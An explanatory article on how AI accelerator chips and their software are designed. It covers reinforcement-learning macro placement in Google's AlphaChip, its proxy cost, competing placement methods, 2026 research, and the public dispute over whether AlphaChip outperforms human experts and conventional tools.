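# AI-designed chips and training infrastructure: how they are made, how much of deployed compute they account for, and how they are overseen

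## What has to be designed before an AI model can run?

AI models run on specialised chips called AI accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the arithmetic in a modern model is matrix multiplication, so an accelerator is mostly a machine for multiplying matrices, with fast memory beside it and fast links to other accelerators. Before a model can run, engineers have to design these chips and write the software that turns the model's code into instructions for them. They also have to build the clusters of thousands of chips used to train large models.

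Engineers have designed chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software since the 1980s, and machine learning is a more recent addition. Google uses a learned system, AlphaChip, to lay out parts of its TPUs, and OpenAI (2026) credits its own models with speeding up the design of its first chip, Jalapeño. These uses raise the questions of how the methods work, what share of the world's deployed compute (the processing capacity of the AI chips now in use) they shaped, and how people oversee chips and software that no person fully designed. The answers depend on which of the many design tasks the machine did.

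### From a plan to a chip

Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers, according to the industry rule of thumb given in *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on automating the work. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process into thirteen stages, which overlap a good deal. For example, a late timing failure can send engineers back to code they thought they had finished.

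In the planning stage, which comes first, managers set targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area is the silicon that the chip occupies, and it largely sets the cost of each copy. These targets conflict, since a faster circuit usually needs more electricity or more room. Architects then decide how many matrix units the chip will have, how much on-chip memory it will have, and how wide the connections between them will be. They test the options in simulators before anyone writes the design itself.

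Designers next write the chip as code called RTL (register-transfer level), mostly in a language named SystemVerilog. RTL describes a circuit by specifying which values its registers hold and what happens to them between one tick of the chip's clock and the next. Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in a typical large chip is new. The rest consists of blocks that the company reuses or licenses, such as processor cores and memory controllers, so it can be hard to say who designed a given chip even when no AI was involved.

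In a step called logic synthesis, a program then translates the RTL into logic gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT. The output is a netlist, a list of the gates and the wires that join them. The program picks gates from the manufacturer's catalogue, which for the newest processes has tens of thousands of entries, many of them the same gate in different strengths. Another program proves mathematically that the netlist behaves exactly as the RTL does. Engineers repeat this proof, known as equivalence checking, after each later transformation, because the tools can introduce errors.

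Physical design engineers then give the chip its physical layout, beginning with floorplanning, which means deciding where the large blocks go. Many of these blocks are macros, prebuilt units such as memory arrays. Placement sets millions of standard gates in rows around the macros, and routing connects everything through ten to nineteen layers of metal wiring. Distance matters a great deal because, on the newest processes, wires delay signals more than gates do. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) reports that human experts at Google spent weeks on the floorplan of one block, partly because measuring the true power, performance and area (PPA) of a single candidate took hours, and sometimes more than a day.

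Verification runs alongside the design and employs more people than any other role in a chip company. Verification engineers simulate the RTL on millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. Simulation can handle the whole chip but tests only the cases that come up, and the last tenth of the test cases can take weeks. Engineers also prove that selected properties hold in every possible case, though this is practical only for limited parts of a chip. Estimates of the total burden differ with the measure. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, puts verification at roughly half of project time. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) puts it at over 60 percent of the design cycle, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of project effort.

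Once the layout passes final checks on timing, power and the manufacturer's geometric rules (the rulebook can exceed 1,000 pages), the company sends the file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. This step is called tape-out. The foundry then makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. The first samples come back 8 to 12 weeks later, and they may not work.

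### What a mistake costs

A bug found before tape-out takes engineers time to fix, but one found afterwards can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. Engineers can often repair a small fault by changing only the metal wiring. After a deep one, they have to verify the design again and usually need a full set of new masks.

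Companies expect to revise the first version of a chip and budget for it, but first versions are succeeding less often. In Siemens EDA's surveys of people working on chip projects, only 5 percent reported a first version good enough for production in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical level of around 30 percent. Siemens changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, so the recent drop is better supported than the earlier decline. The survey cannot identify a cause, but it does show that chips now have more processors, more embedded software and more ways for their parts to interfere with one another.

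A design flaw can also be expensive even if the chip works. In 2024 Nvidia found a flaw in Blackwell, then its newest GPU, that lowered the yield, the share of usable chips from each batch. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip was functional and accepted blame on the company's behalf. Nvidia fixed the flaw by changing a mask. According to Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip*, the company's stock fell by around 8 percent after a report that deliveries might slip by about three months.

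### The software between a model and the chip

Researchers write models in high-level languages such as Python, which no accelerator can execute directly. A compiler turns the model's program into instructions for a particular chip. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication or the attention step of a language model. Chip makers write many of the standard kernels and publish them as libraries, and AI companies write more where speed matters.

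A good kernel can run many times faster than a naive one. The programmer who blogs as yencal wrote several versions of the same matrix multiplication for Nvidia's H200 GPU, using only its general-purpose cores. The first ran at 4 trillion operations a second and the last at 45 trillion, 89 percent of the speed of Nvidia's library. The gap is wider on Blackwell. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Dakkak, Liu and Wang, 2025) begins with a four-line kernel that reached 0.3 percent of the library's speed. The three work for Modular, which sells software for writing kernels, but the size of the gap fits with how specialised the newer hardware has become. A bad kernel is easier to fix than a bad mask because a programmer only has to replace a file, but until someone notices the mistake, every chip that runs the kernel wastes time or, worse, returns wrong numbers.

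Large models need many chips at once, and a program called a cluster scheduler assigns jobs to them. In Google's larger training systems, TPUs sit in 4×4×4 cubes, which optical switches join into rings. A full fifth-generation system links 8,960 chips. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says that a job given less than a full cube has no ring to send data around, so most communication typically takes twice as long. The data center around the clusters provides power, cooling and a slower general network. Infrastructure engineers can correct a scheduling rule in software, but fixing a building with too little power takes construction crews and a utility.

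### One matrix multiplication, from code to circuit

Toulme, in *From JAX to VLIW*, rented a sixth-generation TPU for under a dollar and recorded what Google's compiler did to a tiny program that resembles one piece of a language model. Its first operation multiplies a 16×64 matrix of inputs, X, by a 64×64 matrix of weights, W. In code this is a single expression, `x @ w1`. Each entry of the result is a sum of 64 products:

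Y_ij = X_i1·W_1j + X_i2·W_2j + … + X_i64·W_64j

There are 16 × 64 entries, so the whole multiplication takes 65,536 multiply-and-add steps.

The compiler first converts the program into a graph of about 25 operations and rewrites it in 71 passes. One small rewrite replaces a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625, because division is slow in hardware. The most valuable rewrites merge neighbouring operations, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast memory instead of going to the larger, slower memory outside. The compiler fuses the multiplication with the squaring and summing that follow it into one kernel, and five such kernels cover the whole program. Each kernel then goes through more passes (78 for the program Toulme traced) that pack its instructions into bundles. The hardware executes all the instructions in a bundle at the same time. The kernel with the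 multiplication takes 71 bundles, and all five kernels together take 250.

The weights move from off-chip memory to on-chip memory and then into the matrix unit. This unit is a systolic array, a grid of 256×256 identical cells that each hold one weight. Rows of X enter from the side. On every clock cycle, each cell multiplies the incoming number by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above and passes the total down. The finished entries of Y come out at the bottom.

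Each cell is a multiplier, an adder and a few registers, which an engineer can describe in a few lines of RTL. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into gates, and a placement tool sets the cell beside 65,535 copies. The gates are made of transistors that pull a wire up to the supply voltage for a 1 or down to zero for a 0. These transistors ultimately carry out the expression in the Python code.

A full array performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, exactly the number in Toulme's example. The multiplication takes longer than one cycle because a 64×64 weight matrix fills only a sixteenth of the grid and the sixteen rows of X enter one after another. It needs about sixteen cycles plus the time to fill the array, but the compiler estimated 2,248 cycles for the fused kernel. Nearly all of that time goes to moving data, setting up and summing. Small matrices are an extreme case, but real models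 waste capacity in the same way. SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit* calculates that when one common dimension of a language model is 64, its attention multiplications can use at most a quarter of the array, whatever the kernel. The chip's designers, the compiler's writers or the people who chose the model's dimensions could each have changed that number.

### Three kinds of automation

According to figures cited by Wong and colleagues, chip complexity grows by roughly 50 percent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 percent. At those rates, the effort needed to design a new chip doubles about every three years, so companies automate whatever they can. The phrase "AI designed this chip" can mean three different things.

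Classical EDA software applies rules that people wrote and involves no learning. Shortest-path algorithms route wires, and other algorithms simplify logic or pull connected gates together as if by springs. *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, an article in Tom's Hardware, quotes Igor Markov, a longtime researcher in the field, as saying that "EDA has always been a type of AI", since it automated what people did. That is fair as history but useless as a criterion, because it would make practically every chip since the mid-1980s AI-designed.

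Learned optimisers search for better versions of a design whose logic people have already settled. AlphaChip chooses positions for macros. DSO.ai, from the EDA company Synopsys, searches over design options and tool settings. Synopsys says it has contributed to more than 100 production tape-outs. These systems can make a chip smaller or cooler, but they do not determine what it computes, and the result still goes through equivalence checking.

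Many of these optimisers use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error rather than from correct answers. In each situation the agent chooses an action, and it eventually receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and in modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities. Training adjusts the network over many attempts so that actions with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. In Goldie and Mirhoseini's version of floorplanning, the situation is a partly filled chip, the action is placing the next macro in a grid cell, and the reward is based on estimated wire length and congestion once everything is in place. Engineers call such an estimate a proxy cost, and use it because real measurements are too slow for thousands of attempts. If the proxy is a poor guide to the finished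 chip's quality, the agent will learn to produce poor chips.

Language-model agents write or change the design itself. Here "agent" means a language model that runs tools, reads the results and continues until it reaches a goal. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a small processor project in which a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop, all in 11 messages to a coordinating model. That model issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews to worker models, and the agents wrote and modified all the processor's RTL. Mistakes matter more in RTL than in layout, because a bad floorplan makes a chip slow or expensive, while bad RTL makes it work incorrectly. Equivalence checking cannot catch the error if its reference RTL is wrong.

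One project can combine all three. An agent might write a block's RTL, a classical tool synthesise it and a learned optimiser place its macros. Markov expects the most from agents that supervise the other tools and judge, for example, whether a long layout run is worth continuing. Such an agent influences which layout goes to the foundry, even if it writes none of the design itself.

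## How does a learned system lay out a chip?

AlphaChip, Google's learned layout system, places macros for one block of a chip at a time. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, and each TPU block in Google's tests held up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, the logic gates around the macros. Conventional software places standard cells well because they are so small that an algorithm can treat each one as a point. Macros are far larger, and placing one rules out positions for the others.

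### Why macros are hard to place

A chip's components can be arranged in too many ways to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on AlphaChip, gives the example of placing 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells. The number of possible arrangements is 1,000 factorial, which is more than 10^2,500, compared with about 10^360 positions in the board game Go.

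Scoring each arrangement properly is slow too. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that commercial tools can take up to 72 hours, and their agent needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take about 82 years. AlphaChip instead uses a proxy cost that a computer can calculate in milliseconds.

### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip starts by representing the netlist as a graph. Each macro is a node. A partitioning program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, which are also nodes. Edges join nodes that exchange signals. In the published method, an edge has weight 1 if no register lies between the two nodes, and the weight halves with each register in between. Nodes with more than four registers between them have no edge. Nodes separated by several registers have several clock cycles to communicate,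 so they can sit further apart. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that the public version of the code, called Circuit Training, counts only direct connections.

A graph neural network then turns this graph into numbers that describe each node in its context. Every node i begins with a vector v_i made from its type, width, height and position. The network repeats two updates:

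e_ij = f(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = average of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here w_ij is a learned weight for the edge between i and j, and f is a small neural network that produces a vector for that edge. After one round, a macro's vector reflects the nodes it connects to directly. After several rounds, it also reflects nodes a few connections away. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest that AlphaChip tends to put macros on the same data path close together because this process gives them similar vectors, so the policy makes similar choices for them.

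The agent places one macro per move, largest first, because a large macro left until late might not fit anywhere. For each move, the policy network receives the vectors for the partly filled chip and the current macro, along with general facts such as the number of wires. It assigns a probability to every cell of a grid laid over the block. The grid can have up to 128 rows and 128 columns, though Google's experiments used about 30 of each on average.

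Many of those cells would be illegal because the macro would overlap another one or push some part of the grid past a density limit of 60 percent. The program masks these cells by setting their probabilities to zero, so the agent does not have to learn by trial and error to avoid them. Suppose the network gives three cells probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is illegal. The other two then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent draws one of them at random.

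After the agent places the last macro, a conventional method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches, adds a repulsive force between overlapping clusters, and moves the clusters in the direction of the combined force. The program then calculates the proxy cost. The agent's reward for its final move is the negative of that cost, and its reward for every earlier move is zero.

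This makes learning difficult, because the agent may make 200 placements and receive a single reward for all of them. A second network, the value network, helps by estimating the final reward from a partly finished layout. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, uses that estimate as the expected reward and limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a few lucky layouts do not distort it.

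AlphaChip can apply what it learned on earlier blocks to new ones. Google first trained the graph network to predict the quality of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, then reused that network inside the policy. It next trained the policy on 20 blocks for 48 hours. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the practice blocks come from previous TPU generations and include memory controllers and network blocks. The pre-trained policy can place a new block in less than a second. Engineers can also fine-tune it by training it further on the new block alone, which took up to six hours in the 2021 tests.

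The main benefit in those tests was speed. On Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, the pre-trained policy reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch. According to Goldie and Mirhoseini, the pre-trained policy put macros near the edges and left the centre open for standard cells from the outset, while the other had to learn that arrangement.

A conventional EDA tool then places the standard cells around the macros. For the TPU that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe, Google sent the design to an outside company for detailed routing and other late steps. The team also ran a classical optimiser on AlphaChip's output, mainly to flip macros into better orientations, which shortened the wires by about 1 percent. A layout that Google credits to AlphaChip is therefore partly produced by older software.

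### The proxy cost

The cost that AlphaChip minimises is a weighted sum:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Mirhoseini and colleagues set λ and γ to 0.01. Google released the program that computes the cost but not its source code, so researchers at TILOS, a US university institute, rebuilt it and checked their version against Google's program. TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training* gives the weights in the public code as 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density. Google engineers told TILOS that they used 0.5 for both weights internally.

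Wirelength is the total length of wire that the layout needs, and the program estimates it from bounding boxes. A net is a group of pins that must all connect to one another. Its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins:

HPWL = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

The program adds up the HPWL of every net, counting each net once for every wire it stands for. It then divides the total by the number of wires and by the canvas's width plus height, so that the results are comparable across blocks of different sizes.

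Density is the share of a grid cell's area that macros and standard cells cover. The program averages the densest tenth of the cells and halves the result. Congestion is the share of the available wiring space that the nets would use. The program draws a simple route for each net, counts the horizontal and vertical wires in each grid cell, adds the space that macros block, and averages the worst 5 percent of the values. Both terms use only the worst values because one overcrowded region can ruin a layout that is fine on average.

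A small example shows how the wirelength term works. Four equal blocks, A, B, C and D, sit on a canvas of 10 by 10 units, with each block's pins at its centre. One net joins A and B, another joins A and D, and a third joins B, C and D. In Placement 1, A is at (2, 2), B at (8, 8), C at (2, 8) and D at (8, 2). Placement 2 swaps B and C.

| Net | HPWL in Placement 1 | HPWL in Placement 2 |
|---|---|---|
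| A–B | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| A–D | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| B–C–D | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

Dividing by 3 nets and by 20 units (width plus height) gives a wirelength cost of 0.50 for Placement 1 and 0.40 for Placement 2. The density cost is the same for both, since equal blocks fill the same four corners. The public code weights congestion by 0.5, so Placement 2 has the lower proxy cost unless its congestion term is more than 0.2 higher than Placement 1's. Checking all 24 ways of putting these blocks in the corners confirms that none gives shorter wires than Placement 2, but nobody could check every arrangement of hundreds of macros.

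HPWL gives the exact wire length for nets of two or three pins if the wires run only horizontally and vertically and nothing is in the way. For larger nets it is a lower bound, and real wires also detour around congested areas.

### Annealing, analytical placement and black-box search

AlphaChip's older rivals also work with cheap estimates of quality. Researchers still dispute whether it beats them, but the methods themselves are well understood.

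Simulated annealing starts from a legal layout and changes it at random. In the version that Mirhoseini and colleagues tested, each move swaps two macros, shifts one to a neighbouring cell or flips one over. If the move lowers the proxy cost, the program keeps it. If the cost rises, the program keeps the move with probability

exp(−rise in cost / T)

where T, the temperature, starts high and falls during the run. Cheng and colleagues started at T = 0.005. At that temperature the program keeps a move that raises the cost by 0.005 about 37 percent of the time. Once T has fallen to 0.001, it keeps the same move less than 1 percent of the time. Accepting some bad moves early on lets the search leave a layout that no single move could improve.

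Annealing needs no training, but it starts from scratch on every chip. Cheng and colleagues improved it by running 80 searches in parallel. Nine times during the run, their program replaced all the other layouts with copies of the eight best, so every search continued from a good layout. The searches fit on one server and finished in under 12 hours.

Analytical placement moves all the components at once. It writes the cost as a smooth function of their coordinates and uses calculus to find which way to nudge each one, over many small steps. In Placement 1 above, for instance, the A–B net would pull A up and to the right while pulling B down and to the left. Since HPWL depends on largest and smallest values, whose slope changes abruptly, the program replaces them with smooth approximations. The full objective is

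wirelength + λ × density penalty

If the program minimized only wirelength, it would pile the components on top of each other, because overlapping components need hardly any wire. The density penalty pushes them apart, and the program gradually raises the penalty's weight, λ, until few overlaps remain.

ePlace, a placer from the 2010s, computes this penalty by treating each component as a positive electric charge proportional to its area. Like charges repel, so components drift out of crowded regions. RePlAce refined the method by adjusting the penalty separately for each small region of the chip. DREAMPlace runs the same kind of calculation on software built for training neural networks: the components' coordinates take the place of the network's weights, and the placement cost takes the place of its error. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) credits this with a speed-up of more than 30 times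 on a GPU, and the paper's own DREAMPlace runs took about 24 seconds each.

Mirhoseini and colleagues object that analytical placers can optimise only smooth functions, and so cannot optimise congestion and timing directly. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2021, because newer versions of DREAMPlace give more weight to nets on slow paths, and other researchers have added a smooth, learned estimate of congestion.

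Black-box search uses the score of each layout without any information about how the score arises. Examples include annealing and evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best of a population of layouts. A black-box method can also search over a placer's settings instead of positions. AutoDMP, which *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) includes among its AI methods, tunes DREAMPlace's settings with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next.

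### Commercial tools that tune a whole flow

Synopsys' DSO.ai and Cerebrus, from the EDA company Cadence, extend this idea from one placer to a series of design tools. Chen and Han describe both as using reinforcement learning to choose the tools' settings across the design flow, including placement. For a placer, these settings include how tightly to pack the cells, how many steps to run and how much empty space to leave around each macro.

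The agent in such a system picks settings for the conventional tools instead of choosing coordinates for macros, and the results of each run guide its next choice. Each trial takes far longer than one of AlphaChip's, so the agent presumably gets far fewer of them. But it can learn from the tools' own power and timing figures, which reflect the finished chip much more closely than a proxy cost does.

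Cadence also sells a conventional macro placer, which positions macros and standard cells together. It has been part of the company's Innovus layout software since 2019. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, it took about 20 minutes to place a processor design with 220 macros. A company could use this placer with or without Cerebrus, so the statement "Cadence's AI placed this chip" is ambiguous.

### What changed in 2026

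Learned placers still commonly optimise wirelength, as *DiversePlace* (2026) notes. In 2026, researchers have tried to search for short wires more effectively, to use general-purpose AI models as guides, and to replace wirelength with a better target.

*RollPlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches by revising complete layouts. A placer that puts down macros one by one cannot go back, so a poor early choice constrains all the later ones. RollPlace begins with 20 complete layouts from a fast placer. In each round it selects a layout, favouring those that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. It removes 10 to 50 macros at random and puts them back in 30 different ways, using a simple rule that picks among the legal cells that add the least wirelength. It keeps the best of these trial completions, called rollouts, and updates its record of which choices led to short wires.

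RollPlace cut wirelength by around 30 percent from the starting layouts and had the shortest wires on six of eight test circuits. Runs of 1,000 rounds took between one and four hours, while DREAMPlace needed less than seven minutes on every circuit. The wirelength score in these tests left out the standard cells. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a complete open-source design flow on 19 other circuits, where RollPlace led on several measures.

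*See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Its system, VeoPlace, gives Google's Gemini pictures of up to 25 earlier layouts with their scores, and Gemini proposes a rectangle for each of up to 256 macros. A conventional or learned placer then does the placing. With DREAMPlace, VeoPlace adds a term to the objective that pulls each macro gently towards its suggested spot. With ChiPFormer, a learned placer that puts down one macro at a time as AlphaChip does, it masks positions outside the rectangle. Each run of 2,000 layouts takes 125 calls to Gemini and costs about $7.

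Gemini's suggestions improved DREAMPlace's wirelength on all eight test circuits, by between 0.5 and 4.4 percent. Gains with ChiPFormer were larger, up to 32 percent, though its results got worse on one of ten circuits. Gemini does contribute something useful, since replacing its proposals with random rectangles gave worse results on all eight circuits, even with twice as many layouts. But the evidence that it does so by looking at the layouts is weak, because removing the pictures or attaching them to the wrong layouts changed the results by less than 0.8 percent.

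*MAGE* (2026) uses several AI agents to place the macros in six phases. The agents follow written instructions based on expert engineers' knowledge, such as which macros to group and how to keep their pins accessible, and check an image of the layout after each phase. The system needs no training on the new design, and it achieved better timing after routing than academic and commercial placers on designs for two manufacturing processes. Engineers can read and edit the instructions, which they can't do with AlphaChip's network weights.

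The main argument for replacing wirelength as the target is that it predicts timing poorly. Mirhoseini and colleagues chose it partly on the grounds that it correlates with power and timing. To test the link to timing, Chen and Han made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits and ran them all through the full design flow. They then compared the rankings by HPWL with the rankings by worst negative slack, a measure of how late the slowest signal arrives. The rank correlation averaged −0.03, where 1 would mean that the two orders match and 0 that they are unrelated. All the layouts came from one placer with different settings, so their wirelengths may have been too similar to show a clear pattern. However, Chen and Han also cite a separate benchmark of six AI placers, in which the correlation was only −0.08.

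In the same experiment, the timing estimate after global routing, the stage that plans the approximate path of each wire, was a better stand-in. Its rank correlation with the final result was 0.86, and it took an average of 0.2 hours per layout, compared with 3.7 hours for the complete flow.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, learn the reward from expert layouts instead of choosing a formula. A finished layout does not record the order in which the expert placed the macros, so the researchers assume an order and replay the layout one macro at a time. Each step pairs a partly filled chip with the position the expert chose next. One version of their method trains a network to score the expert's position higher than a random legal one. Another, based on inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which the expert's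 moves would be best. An agent then trains on the learned reward as it would on a proxy cost.

The rewards were tested by how often they scored the expert's position higher than the random alternatives. The version that learned from comparisons did so every time on superblue1, a circuit it had trained on, but only 9 percent of the time on a very different circuit, no better than an untrained model. The other version did so 78 percent of the time on superblue1 and 38 percent on the different circuit. Agents trained on this other version produced wires about 9 percent shorter on average than an otherwise identical agent rewarded for short wires between macros. On superblue1, their wires were still 12 percent longer than the expert's.

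Chen and Han optimized more directly for the final measurements. They made 5,000 layouts of ten circuits, recorded the timing of each layout after global routing, and trained a neural network to predict that timing from the positions of the macros and standard cells. Because the network is a smooth function, its gradient shows which way to move each component to improve the predicted timing. They added the predicted timing to DREAMPlace's objective as a third term beside wirelength and density, then adjusted the finished layout in further small steps.

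On five circuits outside the training set, worst negative slack improved by an average of 22 percent over the standard placer in the open-source flow. The gain was 26 percent on three circuits from the same families as the training examples and 15 percent on two from a new family. However, an optimiser can push a layout beyond the range where a learned predictor is accurate. When Chen and Han adjusted one layout step by step, its real timing improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, because the layout no longer resembled those in the training data. Their program guards against this by returning the layout with the best predicted timing, so the safeguard depends on the same predictor.

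## Do learned layouts beat the alternatives?

Researchers have argued since 2021 over whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than those produced by people and older software. The argument often mixes three claims: that AlphaChip works in production, that it beats human experts, and that it beats the best conventional software. Google's use of AlphaChip in real chips supports the claim that it works in production. The evidence on whether it beats human experts conflicts, because AlphaChip did better in Google's private tests but people did better in public ones. Nearly all the evidence that outsiders can check goes against the claim that it beats the best conventional software.

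### Google's tests on its own chips

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared macro placements from AlphaChip, RePlAce and human experts for five TPU blocks. A commercial tool completed each placement and estimated its wire length, area, power and timing. They concluded that AlphaChip matched or beat the human experts on every key measure and took under six hours per block.

Google has also described two larger comparisons. In one, Guadarrama, a Google engineer, reported results for 37 blocks of a fifth-generation TPU in slides for a meeting on open-source design software. AlphaChip's layouts were better than the human experts' on 26 blocks, equal on 7 and worse on 4.

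*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer responsible for it ranked anonymous layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers, looking only at the final quality measurements. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made each layout. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If AlphaChip and a commercial placer were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5 percent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 about once in 2,000 tests.

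This is the best evidence for AlphaChip, but nobody outside Google can check it. Google chose the blocks and ran the tools, and it has not published the measurements because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. Outsiders cannot tell how large the differences were or how much effort went into setting up the commercial placers.

### The paper that Google did not publish

*Stronger Baselines*, a paper by another group at Google and outside co-authors, argued that the original comparison had used a weak form of simulated annealing. The group added two kinds of move to the annealer, chose better starting layouts and gave annealing and AlphaChip the same computing time. They tested on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from a 2004 benchmark based on IBM designs.

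*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) gives the fullest account of their results. Annealing typically found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time, with or without pre-training. On the public circuits, AlphaChip's wires were roughly 20 percent longer than the alternatives'. On the IBM10 circuit, they were 60 percent longer than RePlAce's, partly because AlphaChip's coarse grid spreads small macros apart.

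In February 2022 a Google committee declined to approve the paper for publication. Goldie and colleagues quote the committee's finding that the experiments did not support the paper's claims. They say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the paper reported, good enough to beat the paper's annealer. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the paper and did not disclose this when he later presented the paper as independent evidence.

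Since the TPU blocks are secret, nobody else can settle which side ran AlphaChip properly on them. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran the same 17 public circuits with Google's public code. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on 16 of them, and RePlAce beat annealing on 15. However, they trained AlphaChip from scratch, so their result doesn't show how much pre-training would have helped.

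### An outside test on public designs

In the same 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, also used newer designs and measured the finished layout. They chose three open-source designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (a four-core processor with 220 macros) and MemPool (324 macros). They built each one for a 45-nanometre process and a 12-nanometre process, where the smaller number refers to a newer generation of manufacturing technology.

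After each method had placed the macros, Cadence's software placed the standard cells, routed every wire and reported the results. The timing measure was total negative slack, the sum of how late each late signal arrives. Google's published figures came from an earlier stage, before detailed routing.

Annealing gave shorter routed wires than AlphaChip in five of the six cases, while AlphaChip had better total negative slack in four. Human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. On BlackParrot in the 12-nanometre process, AutoDMP used about 40 percent less wire than AlphaChip.

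Here too AlphaChip trained from scratch on every design. Google had not yet released a pre-trained network, and the results in its instructions for the public code came from training from scratch.

### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s investigation

Markov's article in Communications of the ACM, first posted in an earlier form as *The False Dawn* (2023), contains no new experiments. He compares the findings of the internal Google group, which had access to Google's code and chips, with those of the San Diego group, which had public code and its own test designs. Because the groups worked with different materials, he treats their agreement as strong evidence. He concludes that AlphaChip lags behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

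Markov also lists what the 2021 paper left out. It gave results for only five blocks, without their sizes or macro counts. It did not say how skilled the human designers were or how long they had spent. It gave no chip measurements for the annealing baseline, and its six-hour figure excluded pre-training. These omissions make the results impossible to reproduce, though they do not show that the results were wrong.

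In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that it was investigating the performance claims. A favourable commentary published with the paper was retracted by its author. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team. Goldie and colleagues say a senior editor told them, after a second round of review, that there was little to correct. The addendum gave results for one more TPU block, and Google released a checkpoint, a saved copy of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

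There is also a dispute over alleged misconduct, though it doesn't settle whose layouts are better. Google fired a researcher who had challenged the work internally, and he sued the company, alleging fraud in the research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a sworn statement in which a Google investigator says the researcher said he had no evidence of fraud, and they say *Nature* found Markov's concerns to be without merit.

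Most of the people involved have a stake in the answer. The AlphaChip team is defending its own method. Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego group, helped create RePlAce. Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. It therefore helps that Cheng and colleagues released their scripts and data and that Google released its checkpoint, which together made a better test possible.

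### The rerun with Google's checkpoint

Cheng and colleagues' updated assessment, accepted by a journal in December 2025, repeats the experiments in response to the rebuttal. This time they started AlphaChip from Google's checkpoint and trained it further on each design. They also added an open academic process kit for 7-nanometre chips, which brought the number of cases to nine, and again measured the layouts after complete routing.

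The table counts the cases in which each of four alternatives gave a better result than the pre-trained AlphaChip. Its last column gives the hours each alternative took to place BlackParrot's macros in the 45-nanometre process. AlphaChip took 64 hours.

| Alternative | Shorter routed wires | Better total negative slack | Hours for BlackParrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence's macro placer | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0.33 |
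| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Under 12 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 11.2 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.31 |

The counts come from the paper's table of results. According to the text, AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six cases, but the table shows five. By either count, AlphaChip is competitive with annealing on timing, though neither method optimises timing directly.

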